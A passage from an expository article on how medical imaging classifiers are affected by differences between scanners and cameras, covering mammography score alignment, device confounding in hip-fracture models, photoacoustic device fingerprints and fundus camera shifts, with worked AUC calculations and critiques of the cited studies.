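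2. Fit a curve of straight segments that sends each score $s$ from the new scanner to the reference score with the same fraction below it: $s'=F_{\text{ref}}^{-1}(F_{\text{new}}(s))$.
3. Pass every later score from the new scanner through this curve, and then apply the old threshold.

In the worked example, the same fraction of women score below 2 on scanner B as below 1 on scanner A. UPA therefore converts a score of 2 on scanner B to 1, and sensitivity and specificity both return to 0.84. The curve never reverses the order of two scores, so each scanner's own AUC stays the same, while the pooled AUC rises from 0.90 to 0.92.

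Raising scanner B's threshold to 2 would lead to the same recalls. Roschewitz and colleagues prefer to change the scores because a given score then means the same thing on every scanner. They checked this with the expected calibration error, the average gap between scores and real frequencies. It was 0.13 on the reference set, 0.29 on an unseen scanner before alignment and 0.14 afterwards. UPA brought calibration back to about the level of the reference set, which was imperfect, perhaps because cancers were much more common in the training data.

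An alignment set of 250 cases, or 1,000 images, was enough to restore the balance between sensitivity and specificity on the mammography scanners. Only about 18 of those images would come from a breast with cancer, so the curve depends almost entirely on healthy women's scores. Results were stable and close to the best achievable with 500 new cases and 1,000 reference cases. Many screening sites see 500 women within days.

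### Software updates as device changes

A software update can change how strongly a scanner emphasises sharp features. The four makes that Roschewitz and colleagues compared also differ in this property, with Hologic emphasising sharp features most and Siemens least, according to *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*.

Roschewitz and colleagues simulated such an update by sharpening the Hologic images from a chosen week onwards, in a clinic that screened 250 women a week. The balance between sensitivity and specificity shifted immediately. They refitted UPA every week to the previous two weeks' scores, which soon restored the balance. However, about 500 women would be screened before the correction was complete, because all the scores used for fitting in the first week after the update, and half of those used in the second, come from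 old images.

They also simulated a clinic that gradually replaces one scanner with another. Without correction, the clinic's overall sensitivity and specificity diverged as the new machine took over. Someone watching only the overall figures could mistake this for slow deterioration of the classifier, but its behaviour on each machine is constant and only the mix of machines is changing. UPA avoids the problem by fitting a separate curve for each scanner, so an update to one machine doesn't change the others' scores.

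Real updates can also have large effects. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of British screening in which the share of women an AI system recalled rose about threefold after an upgrade to the mammography machines' software. The change in the images was hardly visible. Recalls fell again after the threshold was reset.

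Mackenzie and colleagues read the DICOM headers of test images from 498 British mammography systems to find out how much variation a national programme contains. There were seven models, each running two to seven versions of its workstation software at around the same time. Siemens machines used X-ray doses from 80% to 150% of the manufacturer's standard, which changes the amount of noise. One clinic had processing settings named after it. A second set of records covered 26 Hologic machines from 2011 to 2024. Two to six software versions were in use on these machines at any one time, and one version stayed in use for ten years.

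The audit did not measure how any of these settings affected an AI system, and some of the updates may not have changed the images. It does show that "Hologic" or even "Hologic Selenia Dimensions" is too broad to define a stratum. Mackenzie and colleagues suggest that AI developers could avoid much of the variation by training on the unprocessed detector images, but hospitals rarely store them. The group also warns that a clinic sometimes cannot reverse an update that harms the AI system's performance.

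### When the patients change as well

UPA makes the fraction of scores above the threshold equal to the fraction in the reference set. This is the right target only if the two groups of patients have the same share of cancers and a similar mix of cases.

Suppose the reference set comes from a screening programme in which 2% of women have cancer, and the classifier flags 17% of all the women screened at the threshold of 1. A hospital then uses the classifier in a clinic for women with symptoms, of whom 20% have cancer. The scanner is the same, so the scores need no correction, and the classifier should flag 30% of these women. UPA instead lowers the scores as if the scanner had raised them, until only 17% exceed the threshold. This has the same effect as raising the threshold from 1 to about 1.62. Specificity rises from 0.84 to 0.95, but sensitivity falls from 0.84 to 0.65. Of 1,000 women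 in the clinic, 200 have cancer, and the classifier misses 70 of them instead of 32.

Small differences in the share of positive images do little harm. Going from 2.5% to 1.8%, as in the move from the Hologic set to the Giotto or GE set, would change sensitivity in this model by about half a percentage point. Differences among the healthy women may matter more in screening, because nearly all the scores come from them. If a new site's healthy women score higher for reasons such as denser breasts, UPA will remove that difference too.

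According to Roschewitz and colleagues, if a clinic knows the new prevalence, it can resample the reference set to match. If it does not know why the scores moved, they advise against automatic correction until staff have investigated, and they suggest allowing a few days for this.

Part of that check can be automated. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) first test whether the scores or the general visual features of the images have changed. If so, they estimate the new prevalence from the scores, resample the reference set to that prevalence and compare again. If the visual features still differ, the images themselves have changed.

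A test of methods for detecting changes in scanner mix used mammograms from six scanners and a classifier for breast density, the proportion of glandular and fibrous tissue. In samples of 250 examinations, comparing the classifier's scores alone detected only 25% of the changes, while most comparisons based on visual features detected at least 80%. But these methods cannot distinguish a new scanner from a new patient population, since both alter the images. To do that, a clinic still needs the device record and basic facts about its patients.

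### Thresholds in screening programmes

Commercial systems show the same pattern as the worked example. In *Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system for breast cancer*, the AUC was 0.93 on Siemens machines and 0.92 on a second vendor's. At one shared threshold, sensitivity was 90.1% on the Siemens machines and 81.8% on the second vendor's, while specificity was 86.4% on the Siemens machines and 89.7% on the second vendor's.

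Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, encountered a shift in the decision threshold when they ran Google's mammography system at 12 London screening sites without letting it influence care. They had set the thresholds using images from around 2016, and the trial began in late 2023. The AUC for individual breasts was 0.98 in both periods, yet the system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers.

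After about two weeks, the team reset the thresholds, aiming to keep the system's recall rate within two percentage points of the first reader's. The system's rate fell to 6.7% at the first service, which just met the target, and to 10% at the second, which did not. The readers' rate was 4.7% at both. Kelly and colleagues do not attribute the whole shift to equipment, because the case mix and the readers' habits had also changed over the years.

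Their older data, from 115,973 women, isolate the effect of the equipment somewhat better. The system performed about equally well on Hologic, GE and Siemens machines. Among Hologic machines, however, it recalled 10.9% of women screened on the newer Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% of those screened on the older Lorad Selenia. The newer model supplied fewer than 6% of the images from these two models, so their combined recall rate was about 6.6%. An evaluator who stratified only by manufacturer would have missed the difference, and clinics were moving to the newer model.

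Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, asked whether a separate threshold for each device would be enough. They ran ProFound AI, a commercial system that gives each case a score up to 100, on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. They chose thresholds that maximised Youden's index, first a single threshold of 23 for all devices and then one for each device.

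| Device | Cancers | Sensitivity and specificity at 23 | Own threshold | Sensitivity and specificity at own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens Inspiration | 74 | 90.5%, 76.9% | 37 | 87.8%, 87.6% |
| Philips L50 | 35 | 65.7%, 95.4% | 16 | 77.1%, 92.0% |
| GE Pristina | 21 | 90.5%, 77.6% | 30 | 90.5%, 83.1% |

At the shared threshold, sensitivity was 25 percentage points lower on the Philips scanner than on the other two, but Youden's index was only slightly lower (0.61, against 0.67 and 0.68). Scores on the Philips scanner were about 10 points lower on average, even after adjustment for age, breast density and other differences between the women. According to an executive of the manufacturer, the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

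Separate thresholds cut the share of flagged mammograms from 18.6% to 12.7%, with no loss of overall sensitivity. But a radiologist who sees the scores and reads images from both scanners could wrongly dismiss a score of 20 from the Philips, where it is suspicious, because the same score is unremarkable on the Siemens. Aligning the scores, as UPA does, would avoid this.

Blum and colleagues conclude that performance on the Philips remained poor even with its own threshold, and they raise the option of not using the system on such a device. The evidence for this is weaker than their wording suggests. With the new threshold, the system detected 27 of the 35 Philips cancers instead of 23, and the 95% interval for that sensitivity runs from 60% to 90%. The average of sensitivity and specificity was 84.6%, only two or three percentage points below the other devices. Human readers found 33 of the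 35, but this comparison favors them because most of the cancers are known from their readings. The team also chose and tested the thresholds on the same women, which inflates the device-specific results.

### When the ranking fails too

Adjusting the threshold cannot help if the scanner changes how the classifier ranks images. Hickman, Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers*, trained classifiers to identify women in the top quarter of breast density. A classifier trained on Hologic images had an AUC of 0.98 on other Hologic images, 0.90 on Siemens images and 0.56, barely better than chance, on GE images. A classifier trained on GE images had an AUC of 0.97 on GE images and below 0.70 on both Hologic and Siemens images.

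Chance in training does not explain these gaps, since five more classifiers trained on separate Hologic datasets all had AUCs between 0.974 and 0.982 on Hologic images. Differences between the detectors may be part of the reason. Hologic and Siemens use selenium detectors with 70-micrometre pixels, while GE uses a different material with 100-micrometre pixels. Training on an equal mix of all three makes gave the most consistent results, though they were still weaker on GE images. Each training set included only about 2,170 women, so a commercial cancer detector trained on millions of images might not fail as badly.

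Another approach is to correct the image before the classifier sees it, which is called harmonisation. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Harmonize Cross-vendor X-ray Images by Non-linear Image Dynamics Correction*, treat the difference between vendors as an exposure error, like that of an underexposed photograph. A small network looks at the image and chooses a few numbers $\alpha_n$ between −1 and 1, and the program then updates the brightness $I$ of every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, several times:

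$$I_n=I_{n-1}+\alpha_n I_{n-1}(1-I_{n-1})$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, for example, a dark pixel of 0.20 becomes 0.28, while pure black and pure white do not change. All pixels of equal brightness change equally, so the network cannot add or erase a lesion, which is a risk with methods that redraw the image pixel by pixel. Unlike UPA, the method can change how the classifier ranks patients. It also needs labelled images from the new scanner, because the network learns by improving the predictions of a fixed classifier.

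Lu and colleagues tested harmonisation on breast density classification, with a Hologic Selenia Dimensions as the reference scanner. On images from an older GE Senographe, the AUC rose from 0.52 to 0.89. Most of that gain came from restricting the images to their recommended display range, which alone raised the AUC to 0.80. On a third scanner, the Clearview CSm, the AUC was 0.90 with and without harmonisation. Harmonisation improved results there for the two middle density classes but worsened them for the least and most dense breasts. The training set had no Clearview images from those two classes.

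## Hip radiographs in which the scanner predicts the diagnosis

Hospitals send patients to different X-ray machines depending on their condition. Someone who has fallen and cannot stand goes to the machine in the emergency department, while someone with a year of stiffness goes to an outpatient clinic. If the two machines produce different-looking images, a classifier can appear to detect hip fractures when it only recognises the machine. When a disease is more common among patients scanned on one device, pooling results across devices can make a useless classifier look fairly good, whereas in the worked mammography example it made a good classifier look slightly worse.

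### A score that depends only on the machine

Suppose a hospital tests a classifier on 2,000 hip radiographs from two devices:

| Device | Fractures | Healthy hips |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 300 | 700 |
| Clinic | 10 | 990 |

This classifier has learned nothing about bones. It gives every emergency image a score of 0.9 and every clinic image a score of 0.1. The AUC compares each of the 310 fractures with each of the 1,690 healthy hips, which makes 523,900 pairs. In 297,000 of them the fracture comes from the emergency device and the healthy hip from the clinic, so the fracture scores higher. In 7,000 pairs it is the other way round. The remaining 219,900 pairs come from a single device and tie, and a tie counts as half:

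$$\text{AUC}=\frac{297{,}000+\tfrac{1}{2}\times 219{,}900}{523{,}900}=0.78$$

Within either device, the classifier gives every radiograph the same score, so the AUC is 0.50. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags everyone in the emergency department and nobody in the clinic, where it misses all ten fractures. Pooled across both devices, sensitivity is 97% and specificity is 59%, which could be mistaken for the performance of a cautious screening tool.

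For two devices there is a shortcut to the same figure. If $p$ is the share of fracture patients imaged on the emergency device and $q$ is the share of healthy patients imaged there, a classifier that only recognises the device has

$$\text{AUC}=\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}(p-q)$$

Here $p$ is 0.968 and $q$ is 0.414, which again gives an AUC of 0.78. An evaluator can calculate this value from the device records before running any classifier. If a classifier's pooled AUC is no higher, it is little evidence that the classifier detects the disease.

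### AUC within each device

Biostatisticians worked on this problem before it arose for image classifiers. *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve* (Janes and Pepe, 2006) gives the example of PSA, a protein in the blood that doctors use to screen for prostate cancer. Men with the cancer tend to be older, and older men tend to have more PSA. Some of the accuracy that the pooled ROC curve shows for PSA therefore comes from age.

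Their solution is to compare each diseased patient only with healthy patients who have the same value of the covariate, which is the variable to be held fixed. When that variable is the acquisition device, the covariate-adjusted AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy patient imaged on the same device. It is a weighted average of the AUCs on the separate devices:

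$$\text{AUC}_{\text{adj}}=\sum_d w_d\,\text{AUC}_d$$

The weight $w_d$ is the share of all diseased patients who were imaged on device $d$. The adjusted AUC is the average, over all diseased patients, of the fraction of healthy patients on the same device who score lower (counting ties as half). In the hip example it is 0.50.

Janes, Longton and Pepe (2009), in *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis*, simulated a test that separates cases from controls equally well at two centres but gives higher readings at one of them. When 83% of the patients at the high-reading centre were cases, against 36% at the other, the pooled ROC curve lay above the curve for each centre. When half the patients at each centre were cases, the pooled curve lay below the curve for each centre.

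Like any weighted average, the adjusted AUC can hide a failure on a device with few cases. In the hip example, a classifier with an AUC of 0.95 on the emergency device and 0.50 on the clinic device would have an adjusted AUC of 0.94. Separate AUCs for each device are therefore better when there are enough cases to estimate them. *A new test for assessing the covariate effect in ROC curves* (2024) recommends the adjusted curve mainly as a summary for samples too small for that.

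Janes and colleagues also warn that no clinic has to pick out the sick person from a pair. They consider it more useful to set each group's threshold so that all groups have the same false-alarm rate, and then report the overall sensitivity.

### Hip fractures at Mount Sinai

The best-known real case comes from the Mount Sinai Health System in New York. For *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) collected 23,602 hip radiographs of 9,024 patients. The images were taken between 2008 and 2016 on 12 devices from four manufacturers. Software that processed the radiologists' written reports labelled about 3% of the images as fractures.

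The team shrank each image to 299 by 299 pixels and used Inception-v3, a network trained on everyday photographs, to convert it into 2,048 numerical features. They condensed these into ten numbers, called principal components, that capture the largest differences among the images, and used a simple statistical model to predict fracture from them. They built similar models for 19 other variables. Five described the patient (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall), and 14 described the hospital's process, such as the department, the scanner, the date and the urgency of the order.

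The images predicted all 20 variables better than chance. The AUC for fracture was 0.78, slightly below the 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. The AUC for the scanner's manufacturer was 0.98, and for the scanner model it was 1.00. (For these two tests the team kept only the two most common manufacturers or models, so the task was easier than naming one of twelve devices.)

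A recognisable scanner becomes a confounder only if it is also linked to the diagnosis. At Mount Sinai, 15 of the 19 variables were significantly associated with fracture across the whole dataset, and the other four were significantly associated with it on at least one device. A model that used only the hospital-process variables predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89, which was better than predicting it from the radiograph alone. Adding the image to these variables did not improve the prediction.

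The method probably made the problem worse. Condensing the features keeps whatever varies most between images, and the scanner model was the best predictor of eight of the ten resulting numbers. A fracture may be a thin line that disappears when the image is shrunk to 299 pixels. Badgeley and colleagues suggest that the network may have relied on correlated variables because the training set contained only 572 images with fractures. The results therefore show that the problem can occur, but they are a poor guide to how often it occurs in networks trained on sharper images with more fractures.

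### Matching the controls

The team used case-control matching to find out how much of the 0.78 came from these other variables. They kept the 207 fracture images in the test set (the cases) and varied which fracture-free images they compared them with (the controls). If each control resembles a case in age, symptoms and scanner, those variables no longer help to tell the two groups apart, so any remaining accuracy must come from something else.

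A control rarely matches a case on every variable, so the team used Gower's measure of dissimilarity. It scores the difference on each variable from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible) and averages the scores. For example, if two patients are the same sex, differ in age by a tenth of the full range, and were imaged on different scanners, their dissimilarity on these three variables is (0 + 0.1 + 1)/3, or about 0.37. The program matched each case with the closest unused control.

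Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018) gave the sensitivities and specificities in a preprint with the same title:

| Test set | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,970 test images | 0.78 | 74% | 74% |
| Random controls | 0.77 | 75% | 77% |
| Controls matched on age and sex | 0.76 | 78% | 66% |
| Controls matched on all patient variables | 0.67 | 75% | 55% |
| Controls matched on patient and hospital-process variables | 0.52 | 74% | 37% |

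The random controls show that a smaller test set does not by itself lower the AUC. Matching on age and sex, the variables that public datasets most often include, hardly changed the AUC, so a team that matched only on those would have missed the problem. After full matching, the 95% interval ran from 0.46 to 0.58, which is consistent with guessing.

Sensitivity stayed about the same because the cases were the same images and the threshold barely moved. The model wrongly flagged 26% of all fracture-free images but 63% of the fully matched controls, whose symptoms and path through the hospital were similar to those of the fracture patients. It flagged only a slightly larger share of the actual fractures.

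### Why the scanner is not the only suspect

In the last step, the team matched many variables at once, including the department and the priority of the order. It never built a test set matched on the scanner alone, so the fall to 0.52 does not show that the model had been recognising scanners.

The scanner may not be the main cause of the final fall in AUC, from 0.67 to 0.52. Matching on patients' symptoms had already happened to equalize the odds of fracture on the two most-used devices, so the final fall is probably due more to other process variables or to the less-used devices. The earlier fall, from 0.76 to 0.67, could be due to the symptoms, the more even spread of fractures across devices, or both.

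The AUC of 0.52 may also underestimate the classifier's performance. Janes and Pepe point out that matching does not by itself adjust for a variable, and that an ordinary ROC curve computed on matched data is biased downwards. Pearce (2015), in *Analysis of matched case-control studies*, writes more generally that a matched design in medical research may still require controlling for the matching variables.

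The bias can be large. Suppose a classifier has an AUC of 0.78 on each of two devices, matching has left half the cases and half the controls on each, and every score on one device is higher than every score on the other. When a case and a control come from the same device, the case scores higher 78% of the time. When they come from different devices, the case scores higher only if it comes from the high-scoring device, which happens half the time. The pooled AUC is therefore (0.78 + 0.50)/2, or 0.64. With more devices, a larger share of pairs is mixed, and the pooled AUC moves closer to 0.50. The fully matched test set at Mount Sinai included six scanners.

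So the model may still have detected some fractures. Adding the image to the combined patient and process variables raised the AUC from 0.87 to 0.91, which suggests that the image contributed something, though perhaps only finer detail about the same variables. A covariate-adjusted AUC, computed within each scanner on all 5,970 test images, would have avoided this bias and shown how much of the 0.78 depended on comparisons between scanners.

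Badgeley and colleagues argue that such a model, if it works alone, can benefit from any information that predicts fracture. Even then, it would lose accuracy if the hospital moved its scanners between departments. They see a danger when the model assists a radiologist who already knows that the patient fell and came in as an emergency. If the model's score partly reflects those same facts, the radiologist counts them twice.

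The researchers simulated double counting by combining the image score with the other variables as if the two were independent. When they combined the image score with only the patient variables, the AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that accounted for the overlap. Double counting therefore reduced accuracy only slightly in this simulation, and the combination still performed better than the patient variables without the image (0.79).

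### A fracture model that passed the same test

The same paper contains a counterexample, the network that Gale, Carneiro and colleagues trained for *Detecting hip fractures with radiologist-level performance using deep neural networks* (2017). Its training images were pelvic radiographs from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia, which had used a wide variety of equipment over a decade. When Badgeley and colleagues repeated the matching experiment on the network's predictions, the AUC was 0.99 with both random and fully matched controls.

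The Adelaide system differed from the New York one in several ways. A first network located the neck of the femur, where the relevant fractures occur, and cropped the image to that region. This removed the edges of the radiograph, where non-medical clues often appear. The fracture network took images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels instead of 299 by 299. It trained on 45,492 images, and about 12% of the patients had a fracture. Labels came from surgical records as well as radiology reports, and a radiologist checked the doubtful ones, which raised their accuracy on the test set from about 95% to over 99.9%. Gale and colleagues also varied the training images by histogram matching, which adjusts the brightness values of one image to match their distribution in another.

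Because all of this changed at once, the comparison cannot show which measure protected the network. The test was also milder, because fewer variables were available for matching in Adelaide and they were less strongly linked to fracture. Every test image came from the emergency department, which removed the most obvious difference between patients with and without fractures.

Still, confounders alone probably could not produce an AUC of 0.99. At Mount Sinai, where the links were stronger, the best model without an image reached 0.89. A model without an image could reach 0.99 only if the hospital's records almost determined the diagnosis, which is unlikely among patients of a single emergency department.

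### Telling apart two units of one scanner

Both hip studies are several years old, and both hospitals used devices of different makes or models. More recently, *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem between two units of the same model, the MSOT Acuity Echo. All four units in the study were of that model. In photoacoustic imaging, short laser pulses make tissue emit ultrasound, which sensors turn into an image. It can show blood and its oxygen content without an injection.

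Each unit left its own marks on its images, which the team calls a fingerprint. Unit 1 had four broken sensors out of 256 and produced faint rings of electrical noise. On unit 2, every eighth sensor responded slightly too early, and the patient's skin appeared about 1.6 millimetres deeper. The team wrote a five-step correction that repaired the sensor signals, reduced the noise and aligned the position of the skin.

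The correction removed most of the visible differences, but a network could still tell units 1 and 2 apart with an AUC of 1.0 on a test set of 64 people. From a 3 by 3 millimetre patch of tissue, it achieved an AUC of 0.98 with all the laser wavelengths and 0.74 with one. Cropping therefore offers less protection here than it may have done in Adelaide, because the fingerprint is also present in the image of the tissue.

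The team then tested whether a disease classifier would use the fingerprint. They had data from 295 people, 153 of whom had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs. From these they drew training sets of 96 people, each with 48 diseased and 48 healthy people, and with 48 people imaged on each unit. They varied only the link between unit and disease. In one training set, 36 of the 48 diseased people were imaged on unit 2, compared with 12 of the 48 healthy people.

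They measured the link with the phi coefficient. In this balanced design, its size is the difference between the shares of diseased and healthy people imaged on one unit, so here it is 75% − 25%, or 0.5. To see what would happen with other mixes of patients, they reweighted the results from the 64 test subjects. Bender and colleagues report these AUCs:

| Diseased training subjects on unit 2 | Test set with 75% of diseased subjects on unit 2 | Test set with 50% | Test set with 25% |
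|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no link) | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 62.5% | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 75% | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 100% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The classifier trained with 75% of the diseased subjects on unit 2 has the highest AUC of the four, 0.82, when the test set has the same imbalance. On a balanced test set its AUC drops to 0.68, below the 0.77 of the classifier trained without a link between unit and diagnosis. A hospital that tests on part of its own unbalanced collection would therefore choose the wrong model. At the operating point, the 75% classifier's specificity differed by 50 percentage points between the two units.

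The bottom row matches the formula for a classifier that only recognises the device. Unit 2 imaged 75% of the diseased test subjects and 25% of the healthy ones, so the formula gives ½ + ½(0.75 − 0.25) = 0.75.

With only 64 test subjects, the intervals are wide, running from 0.57 to 0.79 for the 0.68 and from 0.64 to 0.88 for the 0.77. Chance could explain part of any single gap, but it is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the gap grew steadily with the strength of the link and appeared again with a different type of network.

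A more serious reservation is that units 1 and 2 were not quite identical. Unit 2 was a newer version with a European CE mark, better shielding around its laser and a more transparent membrane on the probe. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that some of the effect may come from the version rather than the individual unit. The practical consequence for an evaluator is similar, because a record that gives only the model name identifies neither the version nor the individual unit.

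The study also helps to explain why the New York and Adelaide models behaved so differently. The unit was much easier to recognise (AUC 1.0) than the disease (about 0.77), so even a moderate link between them made the unit a useful shortcut. A network trained on sharp images with many clear fractures gains less from this shortcut. A recognisable device is harmless if it does not predict the disease. The classifier trained without a link performed about equally well on both units, although its early layers still contained information about the unit.

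The remedy that worked was to balance the training set so that each unit had equal shares of diseased and healthy people. This means discarding images, and small studies have few to spare. Planning the balance during recruitment wastes fewer images. Where researchers can scan the same specimen on every device, as they can with pathology slides, the device cannot be linked to the diagnosis. Even if a study uses a single unit, imaging all the patients first and the healthy volunteers a year later could cause the same problem, because ageing sensors or a software update could make the two groups' images differ in ways unrelated to disease.

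## Twelve eye diseases on two fundus cameras

Switching cameras can reduce a classifier's accuracy for some diseases but not others. In *From Canon to Nikon*, Tang (2026) tested twelve diagnostic tasks on images from two fundus (retinal) cameras. Accuracy for diabetic retinopathy, the disease that most such studies test, was about the same on both, but accuracy for two less common conditions fell sharply on the second camera.

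### Training on one camera and testing on both

The photographs come from *BRSET* (Nakayama, Restrepo and colleagues, 2024), a public Brazilian dataset of 16,266 images from 8,524 patients. The images come from three outpatient eye centres in São Paulo and date from 2010 to 2020. One retinal specialist labelled every image. Canon CR-2 cameras produced 10,592 of the images and Nikon NF5050 cameras the other 5,674.

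Tang used RETFound-Green, a foundation model. Foundation models are large networks pretrained on many images so that their output features can serve many diagnostic tasks. Engelmann and Bernabeu (2024), in *Training a high-performance retinal foundation model with half-the-data*, trained RETFound-Green on 75,000 public retinal photographs, none from BRSET. During training, one copy of the network processes a photograph while another copy receives a noisy version and learns to reproduce the first copy's internal description, so the photographs don't need diagnoses. The finished model turns each photograph into 384 numbers.

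Tang kept the model's weights fixed and trained small classifiers on those numbers, using only Canon images. Each of the twelve tasks had five types of classifier and four image sizes, which made 240 combinations. Tang tested them all on 2,191 Canon images from other patients and on 5,639 Nikon images.

### Results by disease

For each task, Tang highlights the combination that did best on Canon images. The table lists eleven of the twelve tasks, with 95% intervals and the number of BRSET images that show each condition.

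| Condition | Images | AUC on Canon | AUC on Nikon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic retinopathy | 1,046 | 0.940 (0.916–0.963) | 0.946 (0.932–0.957) |
| Macular oedema | 402 | 0.952 (0.928–0.975) | 0.952 (0.931–0.965) |
| Scar | 290 | 0.964 (0.926–0.986) | 0.955 (0.923–0.977) |
| Myopic fundus | 268 | 0.991 (0.986–0.994) | 0.975 (0.963–0.984) |
| Increased cup-to-disc ratio | 3,202 | 0.871 (0.855–0.888) | 0.850 (0.836–0.863) |
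| Nevus | 134 | 0.840 (0.729–0.903) | 0.795 (0.711–0.886) |
| Vascular occlusion | 103 | 0.954 (0.913–0.992) | 0.906 (0.835–0.971) |
| Age-related macular degeneration | 366 | 0.976 (0.961–0.987) | 0.909 (0.857–0.948) |
| Other | 758 | 0.828 (0.784–0.858) | 0.740 (0.708–0.774) |
| Hypertensive retinopathy | 283 | 0.864 (0.809–0.909) | 0.690 (0.635–0.745) |
| Haemorrhage | 96 | 0.804 (0.670–0.891) | 0.569 (0.451–0.716) |

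An evaluator who tested only diabetic retinopathy would have approved the Nikon. If we treat the two AUC estimates as independent and roughly bell-shaped, the 95% interval for the drop from Canon to Nikon is about −0.03 to 0.02, so even a modest loss is unlikely. The same calculation gives 0.10 to 0.25 for hypertensive retinopathy (retinal damage from high blood pressure). Averaging over the diseases would have helped only a little, because the fall in the mean of the eleven AUCs from 0.91 to 0.84 doesn't show that one of them may be no better than chance.

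For haemorrhage, the interval for the drop runs from about 0.06 to 0.41, without correcting for the number of comparisons. The label covers only bleeding not caused by diabetes. If its 96 images are spread evenly over the dataset, about 13 are in the Canon test set and 33 in the Nikon set. A caption in Tang's paper describes the haemorrhage results on the two cameras as "non-overlapping", but the intervals in the table overlap between 0.67 and 0.72. The drop is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

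### How the gap depends on the classifier

The twelfth task was to grade diabetic retinopathy from 0 (none) to 4 (proliferative, the most severe). Tang scored it with quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement with the specialist beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa=1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the number of images that the specialist graded $i$ and the classifier graded $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the number expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. An error of two grades counts four times as much as an error of one grade.

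With images of 392 by 392 pixels, the best classifier on the Canon was gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. Its kappa fell from 0.692 (0.615–0.765) on the Canon to 0.527 (0.478–0.577) on the Nikon. A support vector machine, which separates the grades with the widest possible margin, used the same 384 numbers, and its kappa rose from 0.635 (0.549–0.725) to 0.705 (0.657–0.752). The rise could be due to chance, although it appeared at all four image sizes. The difference between the two classifiers on the Nikon is much too large to be due to chance, so choosing a classifier by its Canon results meant choosing the worse one for the Nikon.

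The same thing happened with haemorrhage. Logistic regression, which multiplies each of the 384 numbers by a fixed weight and adds up the results, had an AUC of 0.804 on the Canon and 0.569 on the Nikon, as shown in the table. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, scored 0.785 on the Canon and 0.749 on the Nikon at the smallest image size. The Canon images included too few haemorrhages for any test on them to distinguish the two classifiers.

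For hypertensive retinopathy, by contrast, all twenty combinations of classifier and image size did worse on the Nikon, by between 0.10 and 0.28. That gap does not depend on the choice of classifier, though it could depend on RETFound-Green, which supplied the features to all twenty.

Tang concludes that the choice of classifier matters less than the camera. This is hard to reconcile with the grading results, where kappa on the Nikon ranged from 0.07 to 0.71 across the classifiers at 392 pixels. Tang also states, more cautiously, that neither the classifier nor a higher resolution consistently removes the gap, which fits the data better. For gradient boosting, kappa on the Nikon fell to 0.292 when the resolution was raised to 952 pixels.

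The highlighted gaps may also be somewhat too large. Tang writes that validation images, separate from the test images, determined which combination to highlight. But in all twelve tasks, the highlighted combination also has the highest score of the twenty on the Canon test images, which would be very unlikely if the test results had played no part in the choice. If they did, the Canon scores are partly due to luck, and the measured drop from them is larger than the real one.

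Gradient boosting at 392 pixels detected diabetic retinopathy about equally well on both cameras, with AUCs of 0.926 and 0.933, but its kappa for grading fell by 0.165. A shift in scores, like the one on the mammography scanners, might explain part of this drop, because kappa, unlike AUC, depends on where the cut-offs between grades lie. Kappa also depends on how common each grade is, which may differ between the two groups of patients. Tang reports no sensitivity or specificity that would show whether one threshold suits both cameras.

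### Camera, image quality and patients

The specialist judged 18.6% of the Nikon images inadequate, against 8.8% of the Canon images. Almost all of the difference came from the image field, which was inadequate when the photograph showed too little of the retina around the optic disc and the macula. This problem affected 15.8% of Nikon images and 4.8% of Canon images. Focus and illumination were slightly better on the Nikon, so the difference may be due at least as much to how staff positioned the camera as to its optics.

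Tang acknowledges that these data cannot fully separate the effects of camera and image quality. Still, the Nikon's extra inadequate images probably do not explain the whole gap for hypertensive retinopathy. AUC is based on pairs of images, one from a patient with the disease and one from a patient without it. Suppose that inadequate images are equally common in both groups and that any pair containing one is ranked at random. On the Canon, both images would be adequate in 83% of pairs, and these pairs would need an AUC of 0.94 to produce the overall 0.864. On the Nikon, both would be adequate in only 66% of pairs, and the same 0.94 would produce an overall AUC of 0.79, higher than the 0.690 Tang measured. BRSET records the quality of every image, so a more direct check would be to repeat the test on the adequate images alone.

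The two cameras also photographed different patients, and the Nikon patients may have been harder to classify. This is difficult to check because the metadata Nakayama and colleagues describe include the camera, age and sex but not the centre, and the team removed examination dates to protect privacy. The labels could differ too, since the specialist worked from the same photographs and may have missed signs outside the frame.

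Tang did not train any classifier on Nikon images, though doing so would have helped. If a classifier trained and tested on Nikon images reached an AUC of about 0.86 for hypertensive retinopathy, the images would contain the necessary information, and the problem would be the mismatch with the Canon training images. If the AUC stayed near 0.69, the Nikon images or patients would be harder to classify. Training on Nikon images, as at Moorfields, would address a mismatch, but badly framed photographs call for better photography.

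### Other models and cameras

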